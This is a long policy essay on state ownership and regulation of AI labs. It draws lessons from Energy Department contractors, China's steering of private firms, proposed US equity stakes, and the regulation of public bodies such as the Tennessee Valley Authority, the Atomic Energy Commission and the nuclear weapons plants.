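The department also exercises much of what Laffont and Tirole call internal control. It reviews executives' pay, oversees purchasing, and requires contractors to link their accounts to its own. Each contractor is usually a subsidiary that exists only to run its site and needs permission to take outside work. Yet the Supreme Court found in 1982 that these contractors had "substantial autonomy" in their operations, and the guide says the department sets the aims and relies on the contractor for the methods.

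When the department changes contractors, most of the workforce stays at the site. The state can therefore remove a laboratory's management and keep its scientists, a sanction that a regulator lacks. The sanction has not always been effective. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and other critics have complained since the late 1980s that the department did not hold contractors to account. The department responded by making contractors forfeit some or all of their fees for certain failures.

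For AI, the arrangement might ease the problem of public-sector pay and keep an existing research team together, but officials would still have to decide what to put in the contract. A ministry that bought a lab and signed a vague contract with its former managers could have fewer powers than a well-drafted licence would have given it.

### Control without ownership

Laffont and Tirole note that formal ownership matters less where the state can easily override it. China is the obvious example. The Cairo Review lists the ways Beijing can shape what a private lab does, including Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. With so many tools, it has little need to seize a company. The article calls the use of these tools "state steering" and predicts that even in a crisis Beijing would first try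 tighter licensing and direct instructions, though it might nationalize an indispensable lab that still resisted guidance.

In the example above, control of this kind looks worse than either form of ownership. If the state could take a private firm's investment at any time without paying, the managers would stop investing and would still have two masters, so the total would fall to 4.2. Yet The Cairo Review describes China's leading labs as technically dynamic. Either Beijing uses its powers sparingly, or the labs expect to earn enough between interventions to make investment worthwhile.

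China appears to be trying to reassure private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed their place in the system, and official plans promise them support, better pay for talent and access to computing. An article in The Cairo Review interprets these plans as a sign that Beijing knows it can compel cooperation more easily than good research. But the law is weak protection because the party can override it, and the article describes the main risk for China as the state gradually steering too much.

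The United States has fewer such powers, but more than its system of private ownership might suggest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government can also act through suppliers. Frontier labs depend on a handful of cloud companies for computing, and one of them, Amazon, helped set off the restrictions on Fable 5. According to the Cairo Review, such companies may become regulators of a kind.

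Emergency powers are better suited to obtaining a lab's products, or halting them, than to directing its research. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but as a customer it could not rewrite the company's policies. An owner could have rewritten them and moved engineers to a neglected safety problem. Officials also tend to improvise when they use emergency powers. In the Fable 5 case, according to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have made up the procedure as they went along. A lab cannot plan around a power whose limits nobody knows, so an improvised system can damage investment even if officials seldom use it.

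Some proposals now popular in Washington would instead give the state a share of ownership with little control. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) reports that President Trump, like Senator Sanders, has expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Sam Altman has suggested a smaller version, in which the leading companies would give the government 5% of their shares. An ordinary 5% holding would carry some votes at shareholders' meetings, but no right to stop a training run or see an unreleased model. The government would also gain five cents of every dollar that a release added to the company's value. Sanders's proposed 50% stake could bring real control, depending on the shares' voting rights.

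## Whether a separate regulator restrains a publicly owned operator

A state that owned a lab could still put a separate regulator over it and apply the same rules and penalties that private labs face. In the United States, for example, environmental and nuclear laws have long covered public power stations, hospitals and waterworks as well as private ones.

The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that a separate regulator could restrain a publicly owned operator. Their 1977 essay *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* is about cases in which one government agency has to change the behaviour of another. They thought people who wanted more regulation might do better to leave daily management in private hands.

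### Why a penalty may work differently on a public body

A fine on a private company costs its shareholders money, but a fine on a public waterworks falls on taxpayers or customers, the people the regulator is supposed to protect. If a federal regulator fined a federal AI lab, the money would move from one government account to another, and Congress could restore the lab's funding in the next budget.

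Suppose a filter costs $4 million and a plant without one has a 30% chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a private owner buys the filter. If the government will cover half of any fine on a public plant, its manager expects to lose only $3 million and does not buy the filter. The soft budget constraint thus applies to penalties as well as running costs.

The threat of closure is also weaker against a publicly owned operator. If a regulator shuts a private firm, a competitor can usually take over its customers, but Teodoro and Konisky (2015) point out in *Environmental Regulation* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

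Even a public manager who wants to comply with a rule may be unable to, because covering the cost means persuading politicians to raise charges or taxes, and voters may object. A private firm can often pass the cost on to customers, provided its rivals face the same rule.

A public body can also appeal to its allies in government. In 1999, after an Army base in Alaska received an environmental penalty, Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska added a clause to the defence budget that barred the Defense Department from paying such penalties unless Congress specifically approved them. President Clinton said the clause troubled him, but he needed the budget to pass (Davies and Probst, *Regulating Government*, 2001).

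The courts offer a federal regulator little help against another federal agency. The Supreme Court accepted in 1949 that one part of the government could sue another. Since the Reagan administration, however, the Justice Department, which represents most agencies in court, has refused to let them sue each other, on the theory that the president should settle disputes within the executive branch. In principle this cuts both ways, because an agency that receives an administrative order from the EPA cannot challenge it in court either. Some officials told Davies and Probst that the EPA was toothless all the same. (States and private citizens can sue federal agencies under the main environmental laws, but sovereign immunity limits the fines they can obtain.)

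Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, recounts the examples Wilson and Rachal used to support their case. In one, the federal government can threaten to withhold Medicare payments from a private hospital but cannot do the same to a veterans' hospital, which gets its own money from Congress. In another, the Boston Housing Authority broke the housing code and pleaded that it had to keep rents low. Koppell objects that all the regulated bodies in their examples were public, so the essay could not show that private ones are easier to regulate. He adds that officials would seldom cut off a private hospital's funds because the measure is so blunt and self-defeating.

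### What the records of thousands of facilities show

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the comparison that Wilson and Rachal had not. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They controlled for differences between states and years, each facility's record in the previous year, and local incomes and unemployment.

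The percentages sound larger than the differences behind them.

| | Public facilities compared with private ones | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act in a given year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point, where the average was just over 11% |
| High-priority violator of the same act | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point, where the average was just over 5% |
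| Fined, if in violation of the same act | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year, or one extra violation per utility every 50 years |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year, or about one extra every five and a half years |

In the filter example, making a fine one-fifth less likely reduces the expected penalty from $6 million to $4.8 million, which is still more than the filter costs. Leniency on this scale would therefore change only close decisions, unless someone else also pays part of the fine.

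Konisky and Teodoro also found smaller gaps in other sanctions, but these were not statistically significant. They reply that their data cover nearly every facility of these kinds, so they are not inferring from a sample. That is reasonable for American waterworks, but less so for predicting how a different kind of institution will behave. When they extended the air pollution analysis to all large polluters, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant either. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the study is mostly about towns and counties.

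Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* reports his view that privatization can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

In the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson used monthly data from September 1997 to January 2016 to study 728 private and 1,787 government facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act in six states. Government facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator took enforcement action against them. The study found no significant effect at private facilities.

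This finding and Konisky and Teodoro's can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. A public plant might commit twelve violations a year and cut them to nine after an official order, while a private plant commits eight a year whatever the regulator does. The public plant would respond better to enforcement and still have the worse record.

The results also depend on the type of public facility. The government facilities included 1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 others, such as public hospitals and power plants. The sewage works broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but they reported more diligently and faced enforcement more often. The other public facilities broke the limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators, which fits Konisky and Teodoro's finding that public power plants and hospitals are less likely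 to be fined. Earnhart and Jacobson think forces beyond the managers' control affect violations at the sewage works. For example, a town's works can't turn sewage away after heavy rain.

It is less clear why public managers respond at all if fines hurt them so little. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial and institutional forces may motivate them. A formal order could also help a manager who already wanted to comply, by giving them a strong argument to put to a council that has refused to fund compliance. If so, enforcement is useful because managers need political approval to comply, a requirement that also slows compliance.

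### The dispute over drinking water

Researchers have studied drinking water most closely, and they disagree. *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) examined every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. An earlier version, *Public or Private Drinking Water?* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005), found that public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed contaminant limits, while private ones were somewhat more likely to break monitoring and reporting rules. Both results were reversed among systems serving more than 100,000 people.

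An average across all systems can therefore hide differences in opposite directions. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, which are the great majority, and studied a later period. They consider the earlier results broadly consistent with their own, allowing for the differences in method. But the two studies seem to disagree about which kind of owner does worse on monitoring.

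Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), support the 2005 version. Using more than two million violation records and comparing systems within the same municipality, they found more health violations at public systems and more monitoring violations at private ones. They suspect that some of this is strategic, because skipping a test is a cheap violation that may keep a utility from discovering an expensive one. Many of the private systems that missed a required sample never submitted it later. The private systems' better health record may therefore partly reflect tests they did not do. An AI lab, public or private, could likewise have a clean record because it had not looked for problems.

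All of these studies compare systems that may have differed from the start. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, instead followed systems that private companies bought from municipalities in four states, and compared them with similar systems that stayed municipal. The sales led to about 1.4 fewer violations, against a sample average of 1.17, and to a 20% fall in an index of contaminants. This is the strongest evidence here that private ownership can improve compliance. But towns often sell because they cannot afford to replace old pipes, and regulators let the buyers earn a return on new equipment. The sales may therefore have helped mainly by bringing in money that the towns' politicians would not or could not raise. Private systems also tend to charge more.

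GAO's *Private Water Utilities* found errors about utility ownership in the EPA's main database, on which most of this research relies.

On this evidence, Wilson and Rachal were too pessimistic. Public bodies do respond to regulators, and their records are sometimes worse and sometimes better than those of private firms, though the differences are mostly small. The evidence better supports Wilson and Rachal's narrower claim that public bodies escape some of the penalties a private firm would pay.

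### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its dam

The statistics are of little use for judging large federal operators. The best-documented of these is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 and that sells electricity across seven south-eastern states. It funds itself through sales and bonds, so no other agency can discipline it by withholding money. Wilson and Rachal thought it had a worse environmental record than most private utilities because its mission was to supply cheap power.

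Davies and Probst give figures that partly support this for a later period. They call TVA's emissions roughly proportional to its 4.3% share of the country's electricity, but they are comparing TVA with all sources of pollution, including factories and vehicles. Among power plants in the federal acid rain programme, TVA's units emitted 6.8% of the sulphur dioxide and 8.5% of the nitrogen oxides in 1997. TVA's reliance on coal may explain much of the excess, and high emissions aren't necessarily unlawful.

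TVA's best-known conflict with environmental law concerned the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which it began building in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood, and in 1975 the Interior Department listed the fish as endangered. TVA kept building, and a law student and other private citizens sued under the Endangered Species Act. In the Supreme Court, the Justice Department argued for TVA but attached to its brief a statement in which the Interior Department disagreed.

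TVA lost in 1978. Congress then set up a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from the act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam, though nearly finished, was not worth the cost of completing. Congress exempted it anyway that September, in a clause attached to a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates in November.

A private company can also lobby for an exemption, but TVA had the advantage that its supporters in Congress could present the dam as a public project on which taxpayers had already spent most of the money.

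Congress did not always take TVA's side. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal facilities, including TVA's power plants, to obtain state air pollution permits. Congress changed the law the next year to allow states to require them. In 1999 the EPA ordered TVA to fit modern pollution controls to several old coal plants. TVA was able to fight the order in court because the Justice Department does not control its lawyers. It settled in 2011, agreeing to retire 18 coal-fired units, spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls and pay a $10 million penalty. The settlement came 12 years after the order. Duke Energy, a private utility that the government sued in 2000 in the same campaign, took 15 years to settle.

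### Five reactors that could not restart without permission

TVA's nuclear plants faced a stronger regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the country and is separate from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. In March 1975, two months after the commission began work, a worker at TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, disabled many of the safety systems, and led the commission to write stricter fire rules for the whole industry.

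Ten years later TVA's nuclear programme broke down. By March 1985 all three reactors at Browns Ferry were out of service, and in August TVA shut both reactors at Sequoyah because it could not show that their electrical equipment would survive an accident. Meanwhile, workers at Watts Bar, which was still under construction, were reporting thousands of concerns about safety and workmanship.

TVA itself decided to shut down the reactors, under pressure from the NRC, but the NRC then refused to let them restart without its approval. It used this power to demand far-reaching changes. TVA had to submit a recovery plan for its whole nuclear organisation and one for each plant, inspect and repair equipment, investigate the workers' concerns and satisfy the NRC that its management had improved. TVA brought in a retired admiral, Steven White, to run the programme, hiring him through a contractor because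 his salary of about $355,000 exceeded federal pay limits.

| Reactor | Shut since | Back in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah 2 | August 1985 | 1988 |
| Sequoyah 1 | August 1985 | 1988 |
| Browns Ferry 2 | September 1984 | 1991 |
| Browns Ferry 3 | March 1985 | 1995 |
| Browns Ferry 1 | March 1985 | 2007 |

TVA left Browns Ferry 1 idle for so long partly because it did not need the power, so the regulator was not responsible for all of this delay. Still, a federal regulator kept a federal owner's reactors out of service for years, at great expense, and Congress did not overrule it. The commission was equally strict with private owners. In 1987 it ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty.

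The NRC succeeded where the defenders of the snail darter failed largely because TVA could not run its reactors without the commission's approval, so delay hurt the operator instead of the regulator. The dam's opponents had to stop a project that would otherwise go ahead, and one vote in Congress was enough to defeat them. Few politicians would have wanted to force a reactor back into service soon after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The NRC's threat to keep the reactors shut was also believable because TVA could still meet demand with coal, dams and purchased power.

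The commission had limited power over TVA. It could not appoint TVA's board, raise its pay limits or give it money for repairs. Its fines also remained small. In 2020 it proposed a $903,471 penalty over events at Watts Bar, when TVA's revenue was about $10 billion a year.

### What changes when the operator is one secret lab

The statistical studies are a poor guide to regulating a national AI lab. Drinking water law covers more than 90 contaminants, most with a numerical limit, and thousands of utilities take the same samples. An AI regulator would oversee one public lab and have no agreed measure of danger. The lack of comparisons may matter, because Wallsten and Kosec found that water systems broke the law less often in counties with more systems to compare.

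The nuclear case is closer to AI, since the NRC also had to judge a complex organisation and not just take measurements. But much of the pressure on TVA came from people outside the government or in its lower ranks. A law student's lawsuit over the dam reached the Supreme Court, and construction workers reported the faults at Watts Bar. If an AI lab were classified, an outsider would not know what to sue over, and a worker who spoke to a journalist might go to prison. The regulator would need inspectors with security clearances, and staff would need a protected way to reach them.

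America's nuclear weapons sites show what can happen without such scrutiny. Davies and Probst describe them as the country's worst hazardous waste problem. An EPA official told them that around the late 1980s the defence and energy departments routinely refused to accept that the main federal waste law applied to them. By 2001 the official thought this was mostly over, so even secretive agencies can come to accept an outside regulator. But by then the estimated cost of cleaning up the Energy Department's worst sites was $200 billion to $350 billion over 75 years. Late compliance has some value when the harm is polluted soil, but it would help much less after the release of an AI model that nobody can recall.

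A lab's strategic importance further weakens the threat to close it. TVA had other power stations, but a government that believed it was in a race with China would have no substitute for its only frontier lab. A regulator could make its threats more believable by keeping them small, such as refusing to approve one new model or training run, which would leave the lab open and the previous model in use. The lab should need the regulator's approval in advance, as TVA did for its reactors, so that officials who want to go ahead anyway have to overrule the regulator openly.

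The president appoints both the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates TVA's nuclear plants. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the commission and several members of the board. A president who badly wanted a national lab's next model could put the same pressure on the lab's director and its regulator. If the work was secret, the public might not find out that the regulator had objected.

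## When owner and regulator are the same body

Governments have often had one agency both build a dangerous technology and decide whether it is safe. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did both for all nuclear technology until 1974, and the Department of Energy still owns the nuclear weapons plants and regulates their nuclear safety. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not have to generate electricity, so it lost nothing when the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors stood idle. A government that nationalized an AI lab for national security reasons might well copy the arrangement at the weapons plants.

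### How the conflict works

Suppose a national AI agency has a model ready for release, and *p* is the chance that it is dangerous. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a delay would remove the danger but do the public 10 units of harm, while releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000. The delay is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. But the agency's leaders have promised the model by a certain date, and if they miss it they would lose money and standing that they value at another 40 units. They therefore delay only if *p* is above 5%.

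They also have less reason to look for danger. Suppose the staff put *p* at 2% and could run a test that would change that to either 0.5% or 4%. The test is worth almost 3 to the public, because a good result would make the delay unnecessary. The leaders would release the model either way, so the test is worth nothing to them, and a bad result would leave a record that someone had warned them.

A staff member who disagrees has to persuade the people whose deadline is at stake, and those same people decide whether anyone outside hears about it. If the work is secret, journalists, courts and neighbours are unlikely to find out on their own.

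A separate regulator tends to make the opposite mistake, because people blame it for accidents and seldom thank it for an on-time release. If it counts the harm from delay as only 2, it will insist on a delay whenever *p* is above 0.2%. It would have no use for the test either, since it would delay whatever the result. With these numbers, though, the public loses 8 on average from the regulator's worst mistake and 40 from the agency's.

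How strong the conflict is depends on how far apart the two jobs are.

| Arrangement | American example | Who settles a disagreement about safety |
|---|---|---|
| One agency operates and regulates | The AEC in its early years | The head of the agency |
| Two agencies or offices answer to one minister | The Energy Department's production and safety offices from 1985 | The minister |
| An independent regulator oversees a state-owned firm | The NRC and the Tennessee Valley Authority | The regulator, unless politicians overrule it |

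Splitting ownership and regulation between two offices under one minister gives the safety officials their own staff and a reason to put objections in writing, but the minister who promised the model still makes the final decision.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb project from the army. The AEC both ran the nuclear programme and set its safety rules, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer, 2009). In its first 15 years, the AEC spent 70% of its money on developing weapons. It had expert safety advisers but was free to ignore them. One panel warned in 1948 that the AEC's waste disposal methods would present "the gravest of problems" if continued for decades.

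In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to license it. The AEC helped companies with research and money, and supported the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability for accidents. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, who reported to the same commissioners.

Licensing gradually opened the AEC to challenge from outsiders. The agency had to publish standards, hold hearings and defend its decisions in court, and by the early 1970s opponents were using all of these to slow construction. According to the NRC, even supporters of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should promote the industry and regulate it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who steered the reform through the Senate, said it was difficult to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins".

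President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The two successor agencies began work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, an official history of the break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC regulated civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production.

Separation alone did not make reactors safe. Part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. But the NRC then placed inspectors at every licensed site, required better training for operators and tightened many of its rules.

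### The weapons plants after 1974

The 1974 act did not create a separate regulator for the weapons plants. The new research administration inherited the duties of both owner and regulator there and passed them to the Department of Energy in 1977.

This is a useful comparison because two sets of nuclear facilities in one country, descended from one agency, now had different regulators. In 1981 a panel set up by the department reported on the department's response to Three Mile Island. It found that the department had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements, that its rules for training reactor operators lagged behind the commercial industry's, and that it had made only isolated corrections at its reactors.

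Other factors complicate the comparison. Offenhauer attributes the difference partly to secrecy and partly to the arms build-up of the early 1980s, when the plants put off maintenance to meet production targets. Nobody can tell how much an independent regulator would have achieved under the same pressures. A national AI lab in a race with China would probably face similar pressures.

Congressional hearings in the late 1980s brought out much of what had gone wrong:

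- Between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at the Savannah River site ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. The department began to lower them in late 1986, after the National Academy of Sciences recommended it and a Senate committee took an interest.
- In the late 1950s, safety advisers called a containment dome "essential" for a new reactor at the Hanford site. The AEC built the reactor without one.
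- A 1966 report calling for major safety reforms stayed hidden for 21 years.
- A contractor's 1985 memo describing 30 serious reactor accidents at Savannah River became public only in 1988.

The department also produced most of the research on how radiation had affected its own workers. A 1989 Senate committee report concluded that fear of lawsuits had significantly inhibited the department's research on health and safety.

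The department's defenders on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted that its environmental record was dreadful but thought its safety record was good, citing its rates of accidents, injuries and lost working days. These are reasonable measures of everyday safety but poor measures of the risk of rare disasters. The Savannah River reactors could run for years beyond the capacity of their emergency cooling without injuring anyone, as long as no emergency occurred.

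Separating the two jobs inside the department had limited effect. In 1985, after an internal report had called the department's safety work "a disgrace", Energy Secretary John Herrington gave safety its own office and assistant secretary. Two years later, the National Academy of Sciences found that the department still relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because the contractors had more expertise. An outside regulator without enough experts would have had the same problem. In a later audit, the GAO found that the department wanted the offices running its programmes to take the lead in overseeing them, and warned that this carried inherent conflicts of interest.

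### A board that can recommend but not order

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded Congress that the weapons plants needed outside oversight. One bill would have given the job to the NRC, which didn't want it and said it lacked the resources and experience with weapons production. Another would have created an administrator with the power to suspend operations. Defence officials feared that a strict regulator could stop the country from maintaining its arsenal.

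In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which has five seats for nuclear safety experts. The president appoints the members to staggered five-year terms. The board can inspect sites, compel witnesses to testify and review designs for new plants, but it can't delay construction. The energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations within a set time but may reject them. DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* still describes the secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants.

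According to Offenhauer, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first 20 years. That is impressive for a body that cannot give orders. However, the Library of Congress wrote this history under an agreement with the board and drew on interviews with its members. The department was also often slow to carry out the recommendations it had accepted.

By the mid-1990s the delays had revived calls for an outside regulator. In December 1995 a committee under John Ahearne, a former head of the NRC, advised that outside agencies should regulate essentially all aspects of safety at the department's nuclear sites. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary agreed a year later and planned for the NRC to take over within ten years. Her successor ordered a pilot project instead, and by May 1998 the department's position was unclear, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998). The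 pilot sites included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated buildings, so they provided little evidence about regulating such facilities. In 2002 officials told GAO's auditors that the department was "neutral" and needed another study, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002).

The board opposed the change, arguing that the NRC would need between 1,100 and 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year, while the board cost about $17 million. The board also had an interest in the outcome, since a bill introduced in 2000 would have abolished it. Even $200 million a year for 75 years comes to $15 billion, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for cleaning up the department's worst sites. But most of the damage at those sites was decades old by then, so a new regulator could not have prevented it.

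### The case for a single body

If one body operates and regulates, one person answers for the result and cannot blame an accident on another agency. The people who judge safety have the operator's full information and can act on it without waiting for a hearing. Staff also don't have a separate owner and regulator rewarding them for different things. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board argued in its 1998 report to Congress that regulation often caused delay, and that the potential harm of such delay to national security was the most serious objection to an outside regulator.

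The Energy Department had to choose between repairing old plants and replacing them. The Senate Armed Services Committee argued that an outsider who examined one plant at a time might insist on repair after repair, using up the money for a safer replacement. Similarly, an AI regulator might demand more and more filters on an old model when the lab would do better to train a new one. A good regulator could take this into account, but only if it knew the lab's plans and budget.

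Naval Reactors is the usual example of a combined owner and regulator that works. This joint programme of the navy and the Energy Department develops the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers and sets their safety rules. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, insisted on thorough training, written standards and close control of contractors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the commercial industry copied many of its practices. The navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and says it has never had a reactor accident.

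Auditors have praised the programme too. GAO (1991) called it a positive programme in testimony to Congress and reported finding no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices at its laboratories and sites. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* adds that the programme had extensive internal oversight and that its asbestos controls met or exceeded federal standards.

The record shows that a single body can be careful for decades. It does not show that combining the two jobs made it careful, because the weapons plants combined them as well and did far worse. Other features of Naval Reactors may explain more:

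- Its director serves for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of a shortcut.
- The crew live beside the reactor, so the people running it would be among the first victims of an accident.
- The fleet commands the ships, so the people who set the reactor rules are not the ones who need a submarine at sea next week.
- The NRC and its safety advisers review the reactor designs.

Few of these would carry over to a national AI lab. Ministers and agency heads change every few years, and most victims of an accident would have no connection to the lab. The government could copy the long term of office and the outside review of designs, but outside review already gives part of the regulator's job to a separate body.

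Outsiders also know less about Naval Reactors than its reputation suggests. When GAO reported in 1991, state and federal environmental agencies had only recently gained access to its facilities, and the auditors found that Naval Reactors occasionally misclassified documents. In 2014 the navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme over cheating on qualification exams at a training site. The cheating had gone undetected for about seven years.

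### Shares in the companies that the state regulates

A government with shares in a lab has a weaker form of the same conflict. It does not have to deliver the model, but it makes money when the model sells.

In 2026, proposals for public stakes in leading AI companies ranged from 5% of each company, which Sam Altman reportedly suggested, to 50%, which Senator Sanders proposed. In an article on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier quote the senator as wanting voting shares and "an equal representation on each company's board". President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under the plan OpenAI had been discussing with officials, the company would donate its shares to a public wealth fund.

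The government had already taken stakes in two industrial companies. In August 2025 it turned $8.9 billion in grants into about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It received no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government took a "golden share", which carries no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

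The table applies these terms to an AI lab. None of the stakes would let the state order anything on its own.

| Stake | What the state could block | What it would gain if the lab's value rose by $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5% | Nothing by itself | $5 billion |
| About 10% on Intel's terms | Almost nothing | $10 billion |
| Sanders's 50%, with half the board | Any decision that reaches the board | $50 billion |
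| A golden share | Only the decisions on its list | Nothing |

Half the board could block a release but could not order a safety programme if the other half refused. Boards also rarely vote on individual training runs. A licensing authority could block a release without owning any shares, so for safety the 50% stake mainly adds access to the board's discussions.

A state that owns part of an AI developer could lose money by refusing a release. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes an estimate that 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, based on the company's March value of $852 billion. If a refusal cut that value by a tenth, the state would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5% stake and $43 billion on a 50% stake. The price could fall within a day, but nobody would see the disaster that the refusal had prevented.

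The federal government already has an interest in profits, which it taxes at 21%, but it collects that tax whichever company earns them. Owning shares would give it a reason to favour particular companies. Tech Times reports that Anthropic was not in talks about giving up any equity. If the state owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, a restriction on Anthropic that moved $100 billion of value to OpenAI would add $5 billion to the value of the state's stake. Washington already imposed restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, and if it held such a stake, it would be hard to convince anyone that the next ones were only about safety.

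Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect a government that owns shares in AI companies to clear away regulations and suppress competition. They point to Norway, where they think the state's oil investments have held back its climate policy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Norway also earns a great deal from taxing oil and from its own state oil company. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the energy data centres use. This tax would still give the Treasury a reason to want more AI, but no reason to prefer one lab's AI.

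An American example supports their general worry. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil and enforced safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the department split it into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

A government could likewise keep its AI shares in a fund with no say over regulation. But if the shares went to the public, as Trump suggested, voters would still have a financial interest in the labs. A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth only about $125 per American, which would hardly change an election, but a 50% stake in several labs might.

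### Keeping the two jobs apart

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standard *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* requires governments to make the nuclear regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and to give it enough staff and money. If a government department runs a nuclear facility, the regulator must be separate from that department. But IAEA safety standards cover peaceful uses, so they do not bind the weapons plants.

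Governments can also fall short of such standards for years. Japan had joined a treaty that requires effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. Yet when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, its nuclear safety agency still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created an independent regulator the next year.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommends in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises that governments clearly separate ownership from regulation, mainly to keep competition fair between state and private firms. The same separation would also help with safety. For example, the finance ministry could hold the shares in a lab while an agency outside that ministry judged the lab's models.

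Making the regulator a separate body is of little use if the owner controls its money. When Congress let funding lapse in the autumn of 2025, the Energy Department sent home most of the federal staff of its nuclear weapons agency. DNFSB's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026) notes that contractors continued nuclear operations during the lapse and that the board continued to oversee them. A regulator funded by reserves, or by fees the lab is legally required to pay, could keep working in the same way.

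Fixed terms protect members from dismissal only if the president respects them, and a president can also disable the safety board by nominating nobody. The board needs three members for a quorum. A retirement in January 2025 left it with two, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), and Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that it had only one by late October. The original law let members stay until a successor arrived, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 ended this in most cases (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations. It could still give advice, but the secretary would not have to answer it. Letting members stay until they are replaced would largely solve this problem.

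Reporting to the legislature works best when more than one committee receives the reports. The Atomic Energy Commission answered to a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could hold secret sessions and had jurisdiction over all nuclear legislation. The Joint Committee came to promote commercial nuclear power. In the 1980s, much of the pressure on the weapons plants came from the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, which was not responsible for maintaining the arsenal.

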